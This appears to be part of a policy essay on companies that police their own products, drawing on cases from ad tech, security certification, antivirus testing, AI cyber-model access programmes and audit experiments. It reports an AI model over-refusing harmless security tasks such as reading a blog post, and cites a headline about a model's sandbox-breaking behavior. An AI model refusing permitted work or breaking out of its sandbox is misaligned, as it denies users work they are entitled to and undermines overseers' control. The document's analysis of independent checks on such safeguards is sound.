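The advertisers also alleged, citing internal documents, that Facebook had known about the problem since January 2015, more than a year before it told customers. Facebook denied hiding anything and said it had disclosed the error when it found it. In 2019 it agreed to settle the case for $40 million, about five hours of its ad revenue that year, without admitting wrongdoing.

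Facebook's original mistake was probably innocent. The company later disclosed other errors, some of which had made its results look worse than they were. It also didn't bill advertisers by average viewing time, though an inflated average could persuade them to buy more video ads. If the advertisers were right about the dates, the delay in correcting the mistake is better evidence of a conflict than the mistake itself, because a seller has little reason to quickly correct a number that helps its sales.

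Facebook then agreed to an audit by the Media Rating Council, an American industry body that dates from the 1960s and uses accounting firms to check audience figures. In 2018 the Council accredited Facebook's counts of the display ads it had served. The accreditation didn't cover video viewing time, the figure that had caused the scandal. Companies choose which figures to submit, so a seller with some accredited figures can still promote itself with others that no outsider has checked.

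### Separate companies that look for bots

Advertisers also waste money when software, rather than a person, visits a page and loads the ads. Fraudsters run some of these bots to inflate a site's audience, while others are harmless programs that index or archive the web. DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science sell services that help advertisers avoid both kinds. Their filters can work before the auction, so the advertiser never bids, or after the ad has loaded, so the advertiser doesn't pay.

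In March 2025 Adalytics, a small company that researches online ads, published a study of how well this filtering worked. It used records from bots whose operators mostly had no reason to hide them. One belongs to HTTP Archive, a project that visits millions of websites to document how they are built. This bot identifies itself as a bot and runs from known data centres, so it should be among the easiest to detect. Adalytics found millions of ads that had loaded during the bots' visits over about seven years, including ads from brands that paid for bot filtering.

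DoubleVerify replied that Adalytics had confused filtering before the auction with filtering afterwards. It said it removes these visits from the counts used for billing, so its customers hadn't paid for them. In May 2025 it sued Adalytics for defamation and false advertising. The same month, shareholders sued DoubleVerify, alleging among other things that it had overbilled customers for ads shown to bots.

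Adalytics could see ads load but couldn't see the invoices, so its study can't show who paid. The study also doesn't measure fraud, since HTTP Archive makes no money from the ads its bot loads. It does suggest that filtering before the auction often failed, or that advertisers hadn't switched it on. A filter that misses a bot that openly identifies itself is unlikely to do better against one that pretends to be human.

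DoubleVerify doesn't sell ad space, so it avoids Facebook's conflict, but it earns most of its income from fees that rise with the number of ads it measures. Suppose an advertiser buys a million ads at $5 per thousand, bots load a tenth of them, and the verifier charges 8 cents per thousand. Blocking the bots saves the advertiser $500 and costs the verifier $8 in fees. If the advertiser spends the $500 on other ads, the verifier gets its $8 back.

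The fee therefore gives a verifier very little reason to let bots through and little reason to catch them. The pressure to do better has to come from customers who notice failures, and most customers can't. Some may not want to, because a marketing manager who reports that a tenth of the budget went to bots has to explain why. Adalytics also has a commercial interest, since it sells research to advertisers and gains attention when it finds waste. A separate verifier is better than a seller that checks itself, but only if someone else can test the verifier's work.

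### Google on both sides of the auction

Google ran leading tools at every stage of online ad auctions. Advertisers bought through AdWords (now Google Ads), publishers managed their ad spaces with an ad server called DFP, and sales took place on Google's exchange, AdX. An ad server should get publishers the highest price for each space, while a buying tool should get advertisers the lowest. Google worked for both sides and took a fee on sales between them.

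On 17 April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the worldwide markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges for display ads on the open web, and had unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* reported that her opinion cited an estimate that Google served 91% of publisher ad server impressions in 2022, and found that AdX had kept a 20% cut for more than a decade. She rejected a third monopoly claim, about the networks advertisers use. NewsNation's *Google’s digital ad network declared an illegal monopoly* reported that she also found the government had failed to show that Google's purchases of the ad companies DoubleClick and Admeld were anticompetitive.

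Search Engine Roundtable lists four practices that the ruling found illegally protected the monopoly. One, "First Look", let AdX buy a space before other exchanges could compete for it. Another, "Last Look", let AdX see the best rival bid before making its own. Suppose a rival exchange bids $3 and a buyer on AdX would pay up to $5. Without seeing the rival's bid, that buyer might offer $4. With Last Look, AdX can win at $3.01, and the publisher gets 99 cents less.

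"Dynamic Revenue Share" let Google change its cut from one auction to the next. If an advertiser bid $5 on AdX, the usual 20% cut left the publisher $4, which would lose to a rival offer of $4.10. By cutting its share to 17%, Google could offer $4.15 and win, then take a larger share of another sale. In 2019, the same year it dropped Last Look, Google introduced "Unified Pricing Rules", which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for its rivals. Some publishers had done this to offset Google's advantages.

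Although the case didn't concern fraud or AI, it is relevant because Google wrote the auction's rules, ran the auction and competed in it, much as an AI company can write a usage policy, enforce it and sell to the people it applies to. Google also had information its rivals lacked, so they couldn't easily tell whether they had lost fairly.

### The sale the court refused

The US government and 17 states asked the court to make Google sell AdX and publish the code DFP uses to pick the final winner. If those steps failed, they wanted Google to sell the rest of DFP too. In a brief filed before the remedies trial, the Department of Justice (2025) called Google's common control of DFP, AdX and AdWords "the root of the evil". In another brief, the department argued that conduct rules alone would mean "requiring Google to act contrary to its economic incentives and past behavior" and years of court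 supervision.

Google replied that separating the tools would reduce publishers' revenue and raise advertisers' costs. It also said the system handled 55 million requests per second and "absolutely has to keep working for consumers", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Google must rework digital advertising system, Virginia judge rules*.

On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected all three structural proposals. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, summarises her reasons. She considered a break-up too complex, thought that rules on data sharing and compatibility could achieve the same result, and agreed with Google that courts don't use forced sales to remedy illegal tying. She also took into account that AI might disrupt the market for open-web ads, and faulted the government for not securing a buyer. Potential buyers had testified that they couldn't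 commit before examining the business, which is normal in any acquisition. Requiring a committed buyer before ordering a sale would therefore make such an order very hard to obtain.

Google must make its ad exchange, AdX, and its ad server for publishers, DFP, work with Prebid, a free program that publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges. AdX must also submit real-time bids to rival ad servers. Google's main buying tool must not favour AdX unless sending bids there helps achieve the return the advertiser asked for. The rules apply worldwide for six years, rather than the 15 the government wanted, and a monitor and technical committee will oversee them. They don't cover DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers.

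The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief" and pointed out that Google had offered many of the concessions only under pressure from the trial. Macpherson (2026), writing for the campaign group Public Knowledge in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, disagreed and predicted that Google's control would continue. Montoya objects that the judge played down evidence that Google had replaced one unfair policy with another and had violated remedies ordered in other countries. This is the best argument for a sale, because a rule against Google's current tactics may not cover new ones.

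The government and Google couldn't agree on how to carry out the ruling. The draft judgment they filed on 2 October sets out both sides' proposed wording, according to Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*. The government wants Google to open AdX within six months, while Google wants 12 months, or up to 24 for publishers outside the United States. They also disagree about the monitor's authority and access to data. On 20 October, EconoTimes still described the judgment as pending. Most of its provisions start 60 days after the judge enters it, so they are unlikely to have taken effect by early December.

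The European Commission took a harder line in principle. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own ad technology and took the preliminary view that only selling part of the business would end Google's conflicts of interest (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). That view was still preliminary a year later, when the American court refused to order a sale.

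Publishers are also seeking damages. A New York judge ruled in October 2025 that Google couldn't reargue the Virginia findings, though publishers still have to prove that Google's conduct harmed them and by how much. A year later the judge allowed jury trials, and Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026) puts the claims at $3.2 billion. Google has asked for a pause, which the publishers oppose, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

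### Degrees of separation

A forced sale is the most drastic way to separate two jobs done by the same company. Milder arrangements cost less but leave more of the original incentive in place.

| Arrangement | Example | What the two sides still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal barrier | Share research and investment banking at large American banks, since 2003 | Owner, top managers and profits | Supervision, and useful information that no longer reaches colleagues |
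| Separate subsidiary | Openreach, which runs the British phone network for its owner, BT | Owner and source of capital | A second board and management, and the transfer of staff and assets |
| Ban on serving both sides | A 2023 US Senate bill aimed at the largest ad technology companies | Possibly customers | Companies must leave a business, and customers lose the convenience of one supplier |
| Forced sale | The sale of AdX that the US government sought | Nothing, if the buyer is independent | Years of litigation, technical disruption and the search for a buyer |

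The banks' barrier followed a scandal in which analysts publicly recommended shares they disparaged in private, because their employers wanted business from the companies that issued them. Ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, and the settlement stopped investment bankers from influencing analysts' pay. An internal barrier is much stronger when it covers pay and promotion as well as conversations, but it still depends on senior managers who are responsible for the profits of both departments.

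Banning a specific conflict of interest can restrict a company less than forcing it to sell a business. Auditors, for example, may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but they can sell it to others. A similar rule could stop a company that sells a generator from certifying a rival's, without making it leave either business entirely.

A sale also takes time. In late 2025 Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* estimated that appeals could last 18 to 30 months and delay any break-up of Google until well into 2028. The conduct may have changed completely by then. American agencies have failed in all three recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Those attempts relied on competition law, which doesn't prohibit a company from policing its own customers badly. Separating sales from policing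 at AI companies would therefore probably need a new law.

### Which parts of AI policing could move

Selling off a whole trust and safety department would make little sense, because its only customer is the company that owns it, and after a sale it would depend on a contract with that company. AdX, by contrast, earns fees from its own customers, so a new owner could run it as a business. It is more useful to consider each of the department's functions separately.

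An outside body could take over watermark detection if generator companies shared their secret keys with it. A journalist could then check a picture once instead of visiting each company's page, and no company would judge its own output. The outside body could keep the keys in secure hardware to prevent forgery, and log and limit queries to make evasion harder.

Fairoze and colleagues (2023) designed a text watermark that others can check without the company sharing its secret key. The company uses that key to make a digital signature, which its software embeds in the text one bit at a time. The software generates a short stretch of text, computes a bit (0 or 1) from it, and tries different wording until the bit matches the next one in the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can recover and check the signature but can't forge a new one. The signature needs hundreds of bits, so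 the method suits long texts, and editing the text can damage the signature.

Content classifiers are easier to move to an outside supplier because they mostly need only the text or image being checked. Meta released one, Llama Guard, as a free download in 2023, so businesses can already use one company's generator with another company's classifier. An outside supplier could also set the enforcement threshold, which would take that decision away from people with sales targets. But the developer would still have to train the model itself to refuse harmful requests.

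Sending every prompt to the classifier's supplier would raise privacy problems and slow the answers down. The supplier could instead install the classifier on the generator company's computers, but then the generator company could ignore its warnings. To prevent that, the supplier would need a record of how many warnings the company overruled and why. A supplier that the generator company chooses and pays may also lose its contract if it blocks too many paying customers. Someone else should therefore test the classifier regularly with known examples of misuse, as Adalytics did with known bots in ad verification.

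Enforcement against accounts is the hardest function to move to an outside company, because it depends on the seller's private logs and payment records. Anthropic's business customers objected even to its own employees reading their logs, so they would be unlikely to accept a second company doing so. Waiting for an outsider to review a case could also give a criminal more time.

An internal barrier suits enforcement better than selling off the unit. The head of enforcement could report to the board, with a budget and pay that don't depend on sales. Sales staff could supply facts about a customer but couldn't veto a ban. At Meta, by contrast, enforcement staff wanted to check that colleagues in ad sales wouldn't object. An outsider could then examine a random sample of decisions, including decisions to leave an account open. Outsiders could also hear appeals, since each involves only one file.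 Meta already lets its Oversight Board make binding decisions on individual posts.

A company the size of Google could easily afford a separate enforcement department, but a voice-cloning start-up with 40 employees might not be able to afford enough moderators if they had to be independent. A shared outside service would suit start-ups like this better, at least for classifiers and watermark detection.

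### Proposals for AI companies

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed what they call regulatory markets. A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of a given harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules and check that the company followed them. The government could revoke the licence of a regulator that performed badly.

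Clark's proposal would separate rule-making and checking from sales but leave daily enforcement with the company. His position gives him an interest in the form regulation takes, although the proposal would also bind Anthropic. Its main weakness, similar to that of ad verification, is that companies would choose and pay their regulators and might prefer lenient ones. The threat of losing a licence would discourage leniency only if the government could measure the results without relying on figures from the regulators or the companies.

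SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed voluntary certification of AI products by independent organisations approved by the state. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. This would have given them a reason to submit to outside checks, but it would also have reduced the share of the harm they expected to pay for. A lenient certifier could therefore have left the public worse off than no certifier.

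## The security industry: selling products and protection against their flaws

Computer security has relied for decades on outside certifiers like those in SB 813, with mixed results. Some security companies also sell both software and protection against that software's flaws, much as a voice-cloning company can sell a detector for cloned voices.

### Microsoft's paid logs

Microsoft hosts email for governments and businesses and sells them add-ons to secure it. In January 2023 it reported security revenue of more than $20 billion a year. That May, hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. They had obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to authenticate people logging in. Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how they had obtained it, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review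 of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

The State Department discovered the breach in June and told Microsoft. The department's security staff had set up an alert that searched a log of mailbox access, which Microsoft supplied only with a premium service. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought that service. At 2023 list prices for businesses, the top licence, which included the log, cost $57 per user a month, and the one below it cost $36. Upgrading 10,000 employees would have cost about $2.5 million a year, although the upgrade also included many other features.

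Microsoft switched on the log for the other victims after the breach, but it hadn't collected their earlier data. It initially gave the Commerce Department 21 June as the date hackers reached the department's email, but later records put the date at 6 June. British investigators couldn't properly check Microsoft's account either, because the British victims also lacked the log. These customers had to rely on Microsoft to tell them how much damage its own security failure had done.

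The paywall didn't cause the breach, and customers who bought the log would still have had to analyse it to find the intrusion. The board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail, which would be difficult for small ones. Microsoft's teams had additional records and still missed the intrusion, which looks more like carelessness than a plan to sell licences. The board blamed a corporate culture that gave security too little priority.

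Still, selling the log separately gave Microsoft a reason to leave it out of the standard product. Eight days after disclosing the breach, under pressure from the US government, the company announced that standard customers would get the log at no extra charge. The cost of storing the data can't have been much of an obstacle, though Microsoft still charged extra for longer storage.

The board, a panel of government officials and outside experts, recommended that all cloud companies include such logs for free. It couldn't order Microsoft to do anything, but its repeated questions led the company to correct its public explanation of the key's theft. Microsoft had published the explanation in September 2023 and admitted to the board in November that it was inaccurate, but didn't update it until the following March.

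Sales may have mattered more in an earlier case. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer, told ProPublica in 2024 that he had found a weakness in a widely used login product in 2016 and spent years pressing the company to deal with it. CPO Magazine's *Microsoft Whistleblower* reports that Microsoft was preparing a major bid for the government's cloud business and that, by Harris's account, a product leader told him acknowledging the flaw would shake customers' confidence. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. Within months, US officials confirmed that Russian hackers had carried out the SolarWinds attack, in which they used the flaw to take data from several federal agencies.

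Microsoft replied that its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. Its security staff had reasoned that a hacker would need to break into a customer's own servers before exploiting the flaw. Harris's temporary fix would also have taken away customers' ability to open nearly every work program with a single login, according to a reprint of the story in Asia Times. These are respectable reasons for not forcing the fix on everyone, but they don't explain why Microsoft didn't warn its customers and let them choose, as Harris did with the New York Police Department.

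The evidence about Microsoft's motive comes mainly from Harris. The Cyber Safety Review Board could have tested it but never investigated SolarWinds, even though President Biden had ordered it to (Schneier on Security, 2024). In June 2024, Microsoft's president accepted responsibility for every issue in a highly critical government report (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024), but that report covered the 2023 breach, not Harris's claims.

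Microsoft has since tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. Joyce (2024), a member of the board that criticised the company, credits it in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with "significant effort" to repair old weaknesses. The Trump administration dismissed all the board's members in January 2025.

### Symantec's certificates

A web browser uses a website's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. Certificate authorities, the companies that sell these certificates, must first check that the buyer controls the site's address. They earn money from each certificate and spend money on each check, so they profit from careless checks until someone notices.

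Symantec, an American security company, ran one of the largest web certificate businesses, with brands such as VeriSign and GeoTrust. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for Google.com that Google hadn't requested (HTML Goodies, *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates*, 2017). Google then required Symantec to record in public logs every certificate it issued from June 2016 on. In January 2017 an outside researcher who had searched such logs reported more certificates that the owners of the web addresses hadn't requested (Böck, *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*, 2017).

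According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the Chrome browser team's investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security deficiencies at these organisations. Tom's Hardware's *Google To Distrust Symantec Certificates* reports that the count of improperly issued certificates rose from 127 to 30,000 during the investigation.

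Symantec strongly objected to Google's action, as CircleID (2017) reported. It said that only 127 certificates were wrong and that nobody had come to harm. Those 127 had identified faults, while the 30,000 were certificates from organisations whose checks Google no longer trusted. Even if the other 29,873 were all genuine, which would make only about 0.4% faulty, Symantec could not show that they had been properly checked, and a certificate is supposed to save the visitor from having to guess.

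Google first proposed cutting the life of new Symantec certificates to nine months or less and gradually rejecting the existing ones. After months of public debate, the Chrome team and others in the industry agreed that Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 starting in April 2018, and almost all the rest starting in October 2018. The delay gave website owners, who had done nothing wrong, time to buy replacements. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, adopted a similar plan. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert.

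The browser makers could enforce the rules because a certificate is useless if browsers reject it. Chrome alone handled more than half of web browsing, and websites could easily switch to another authority, so Google could end Symantec's certificate sales without forcing its customers' websites offline. Google also didn't depend on Symantec for income, and it could get evidence from the public logs instead of relying on Symantec. C2PA could in theory use its trust list for Content Credentials in the same way, but companies that sell generators hold most of the seats on its steering committee.

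Google and Mozilla had interests of their own. Google was a victim of one of the bad certificates, and in January 2017 it announced its own certificate authority. Mozilla had helped found Let's Encrypt, which Google also sponsored and which competed with Symantec by giving certificates away. The debate was open, so anyone could read the evidence and Symantec's answers, and this limited the risk that Google and Mozilla would treat Symantec unfairly. Browser makers also have a reason to be lenient, because some users will switch if their browser blocks thousands of websites that still work in others. Google therefore had more to gain from a timetable that other browsers would follow, for much the same reason that OpenAI preferred a watermarking rule that also bound its rivals.

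### Antivirus tests

Most buyers cannot tell how well an antivirus program works, because it looks the same whether it stops every malicious file or only half of them. They rely on laboratories that test the programs against malicious files and publish scores. Vendors pay the laboratories to include their products in many of these tests and then advertise the results.

In April 2015 three laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, announced that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had been sending them a different product from the one most of its users had. The test version relied on a detection engine from the Romanian company Bitdefender. In the version for Qihoo's main market, that engine was off by default and Qihoo's own engine was on. According to the laboratories' data, this arrangement would give users considerably less protection and more false alarms. Qihoo eventually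 confirmed the difference.

Qihoo gave its antivirus program away and earned most of its money from advertising and games, so it benefited when good test scores attracted users. The laboratories withdrew the awards they had given it that year. Soon after, they took similar action against Tencent, another Chinese company, whose products contained adjustments that made them faster in tests but did little for ordinary users.

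The laboratories were punishing their own customers, which suggests that payment by vendors doesn't always make a tester lenient. A laboratory's certificate is worth paying for only while buyers trust it, and because the three laboratories acted together, they didn't have to fear that Qihoo would leave one of them for another. But they had given the altered product high scores until they noticed the substitution, and nobody knows how many other substitutions they missed. Experiments on auditors' pay offer better evidence of what happens when a company chooses and pays its examiner.

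The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, founded in 2008, is a joint body of testers and vendors. In 2018 it adopted a standard under which a laboratory announces a test in advance, publishes its plan, discloses who paid for it and lets vendors comment on the method. NSS Labs, an American testing company, sued the organisation and three vendors that year, accusing them of conspiring to boycott testers that didn't follow the standard. It dropped the case in 2019. Its complaint points to a weakness in the standard, which vendors helped write even though it governs tests of their own products.

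Disclosure also doesn't stop a vendor from submitting a special version for testing. A tester can prevent that by getting the product the way any customer would, as Consumer Reports does by buying from shops. This is harder for software that runs on the seller's computers, including most AI generators and detectors. The seller can change the software at any time, and could recognise a tester's account and give it a better version. The tester would need accounts that the seller can't identify.

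### AI models that find software flaws

AI companies now sell models that find software flaws, which defenders can repair and attackers can exploit. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. If it flags a cybersecurity request, most Claude applications pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Customers must apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions.

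Anthropic vets security professionals at three levels, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Two days |
| Red Team Access, for authorised testing of systems' defences | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of professional testing work, such as an accreditation, and background checks on staff | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays |
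| Specialized Access, for testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test those systems, and a reason why the level below isn't enough | None |

Approval can be quick. A researcher writing in AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked one morning and approved that afternoon, under an earlier version of the programme. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the vetting to a bank's checks on its customers and wonders whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from lawsuits. The motive may not matter much, since fear of lawsuits is one reason companies act on harm to others.

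OpenAI's equivalent scheme, Daybreak, has two levels. Individuals and organisations can apply for Blue, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious programs. Red covers advanced security testing and is open only to organisations. Approved Blue users get fewer refusals on some models, but OpenAI requires Red for its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion gives OpenAI a lot of discretion and could favour large companies.

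Unlike Microsoft with its logs, Anthropic doesn't charge more for the restricted version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes, the same as Fable. A scan that read 50 million tokens of code and wrote 5 million would cost $600 with either model. Anthropic profits from approval mainly because approved customers can buy more work from the model. OpenAI's guide to Daybreak lists no separate fee for approval and warns that a purchase doesn't guarantee access.

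Both companies also handle complaints about their own decisions. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, and the company can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees violations of its policies. The programme's rules don't provide for an appeal to anyone outside the company. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, but its role doesn't include hearing complaints. OpenAI tells approved users whose harmless requests are still blocked to contact its support staff.

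The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists some of the company's reasons for refusing an organisation: doubts about who the applicant is, the risk that a government could compel the applicant to hand over access, and work done primarily for military, intelligence or police customers. These reasons are sensible, but without figures on approvals and refusals, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic applies them equally to its largest customers.

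#### The case for early access

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) repeats the argument from the company's espionage report that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Timing is a large part of the argument. In April 2026 the company gave about 40 organisations an early version of Mythos so they could repair important software before attackers got a similar model.

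Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and the companies that maintain the software can together fix 100 a month. If attackers get a comparable model six months later, 400 flaws will remain for them to find. If the lab gives access to only half the companies, which fix 50 a month, 700 will remain. Wider access gets more flaws fixed, but each new user adds a risk that the model reaches an attacker.

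The two companies initially struck this balance differently. OpenAI tried to make its tools more widely available to verified defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic's first partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and it gave participants $100 million in usage credits, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. By June it had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. It planned to prioritize essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers next, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

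Anthropic also restricted what participants could tell others about the flaws they found. Some secrecy is justified because announcing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. But a contract that stops a company from warning others can leave them exposed. Anthropic later eased the restrictions, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, which quotes a critic arguing that no contract should prevent warnings about urgent risks.

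#### Choosing customers and competitors

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and notes that selective access lets the labs limit dangerous abilities while earning money from them. Some of these organisations compete with the labs, which also sell security tools.

On 21 August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, its tool for scanning customers' code (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). It was also working with partners to build Mythos into their products. But in October Anthropic still wasn't reviewing applications to its verification programme from companies that wanted to sell products with Mythos built in. It has since begun accepting applications for defensive products that don't let customers direct the model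 or see its raw output.

Anthropic's product therefore had a head start of at least six weeks over products from security companies outside the partnerships, a little like the advantage "First Look" gave Google's ad exchange. Safety may explain the delay, because Anthropic can supervise its own scanner more easily than someone else's. The company could make that explanation more convincing by publishing the date each kind of applicant became eligible and holding its own products to the same schedule.

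#### Who checks the safeguards

Anthropic also loses customers when its models block too much. When it launched Fable 5 in June, an IBM security researcher complained that the model rejected harmless tasks such as reading a blog post, according to SC Media. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic says the new safeguards protect as well as the old ones, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

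The fall in blocked requests can't show whether that is true. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, of which 100 were dangerous, and the new ones block 450. If those 450 include all 100 dangerous requests, Anthropic has stopped blocking 550 harmless requests without losing any protection. If they include only 45, it has pleased its customers but now lets through 55 dangerous requests. An outside tester could tell these cases apart using a fixed set of harmless and dangerous requests.

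The US government has shown that it can cut off a lab's market, as the browser makers did with Symantec. In June 2026 it imposed limits that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Symantec's customers had months to find a replacement, but Anthropic's lost access suddenly, including those using the models for defence. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, described how a shutdown meant to stop attackers can also deprive defenders of tools they use. Ticong (2026), in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, reported on 1 July that the White House had cleared both models.

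Symantec's case was also discussed in a public forum, where outsiders could examine the evidence and suggest a gentler timetable. A government review that relies on secret evidence is harder to check, and the government isn't neutral. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, and its intelligence agencies exploit software flaws as well as help fix them.

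## Independent audits and who pays for them

The antivirus laboratories took money from the vendors they tested and still punished some of them, but we can't tell from one scandal how payment usually affects an examiner. The best evidence comes from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to undergo a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that the original system had strict formal rules. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could remove those who cheated, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in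 a row. But the factory chose and paid its auditor. The fee averaged about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that should have cost up to about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so auditors were probably inventing some readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly place about half of 473 factories around the state's two largest cities under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the result. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

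Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked some factories that were still under the old rules.

| Rules | Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | Readings within the legal limit, according to the re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% |
| New | 67% | 62% |

The gap between auditors' reports and the re-checks shrank from 29 percentage points to 5. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly on the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors.

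About six months after the last audit visits, the factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. These factories also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator usually kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for factories far over the limit.

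The researchers tested random assignment, central payment, re-checks and pay for accuracy only together, because they had too few factories to test each separately. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that it helped, but they hadn't randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent readings. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient would still win business.

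In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any say in the match. Factories pay a fixed fee. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and forbid them to accept gifts, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India (2025) notes that the rules don't mention conflicts that arise from how auditors are paid, and leave fees to later guidelines.

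Re-checking an AI audit would be less precise than re-checking a pollution audit, because two people who read the same chatbot conversation may disagree about whether it breaks a rule, while two people who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers. An AI auditor would therefore have more room to be lenient without obviously lying.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

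Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, which is also a judgment that is hard to verify at the time. Until about 1970, they earned their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the gap between those dates to test whether who paid affected ratings, comparing the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. Once S&P charged issuers too, the difference disappeared because S&P had raised its ratings, mainly for riskier bonds and those likely to bring it larger fees. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison by Strobl and Xia, in which an agency paid by issuers rated companies more favourably than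 one paid by investors, and the difference was larger where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a reform like Gujarat's, in which a board would assign credit rating agencies to rate complex securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and regulators never set up the system.

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also made independent members of the company's board responsible for hiring the auditor.

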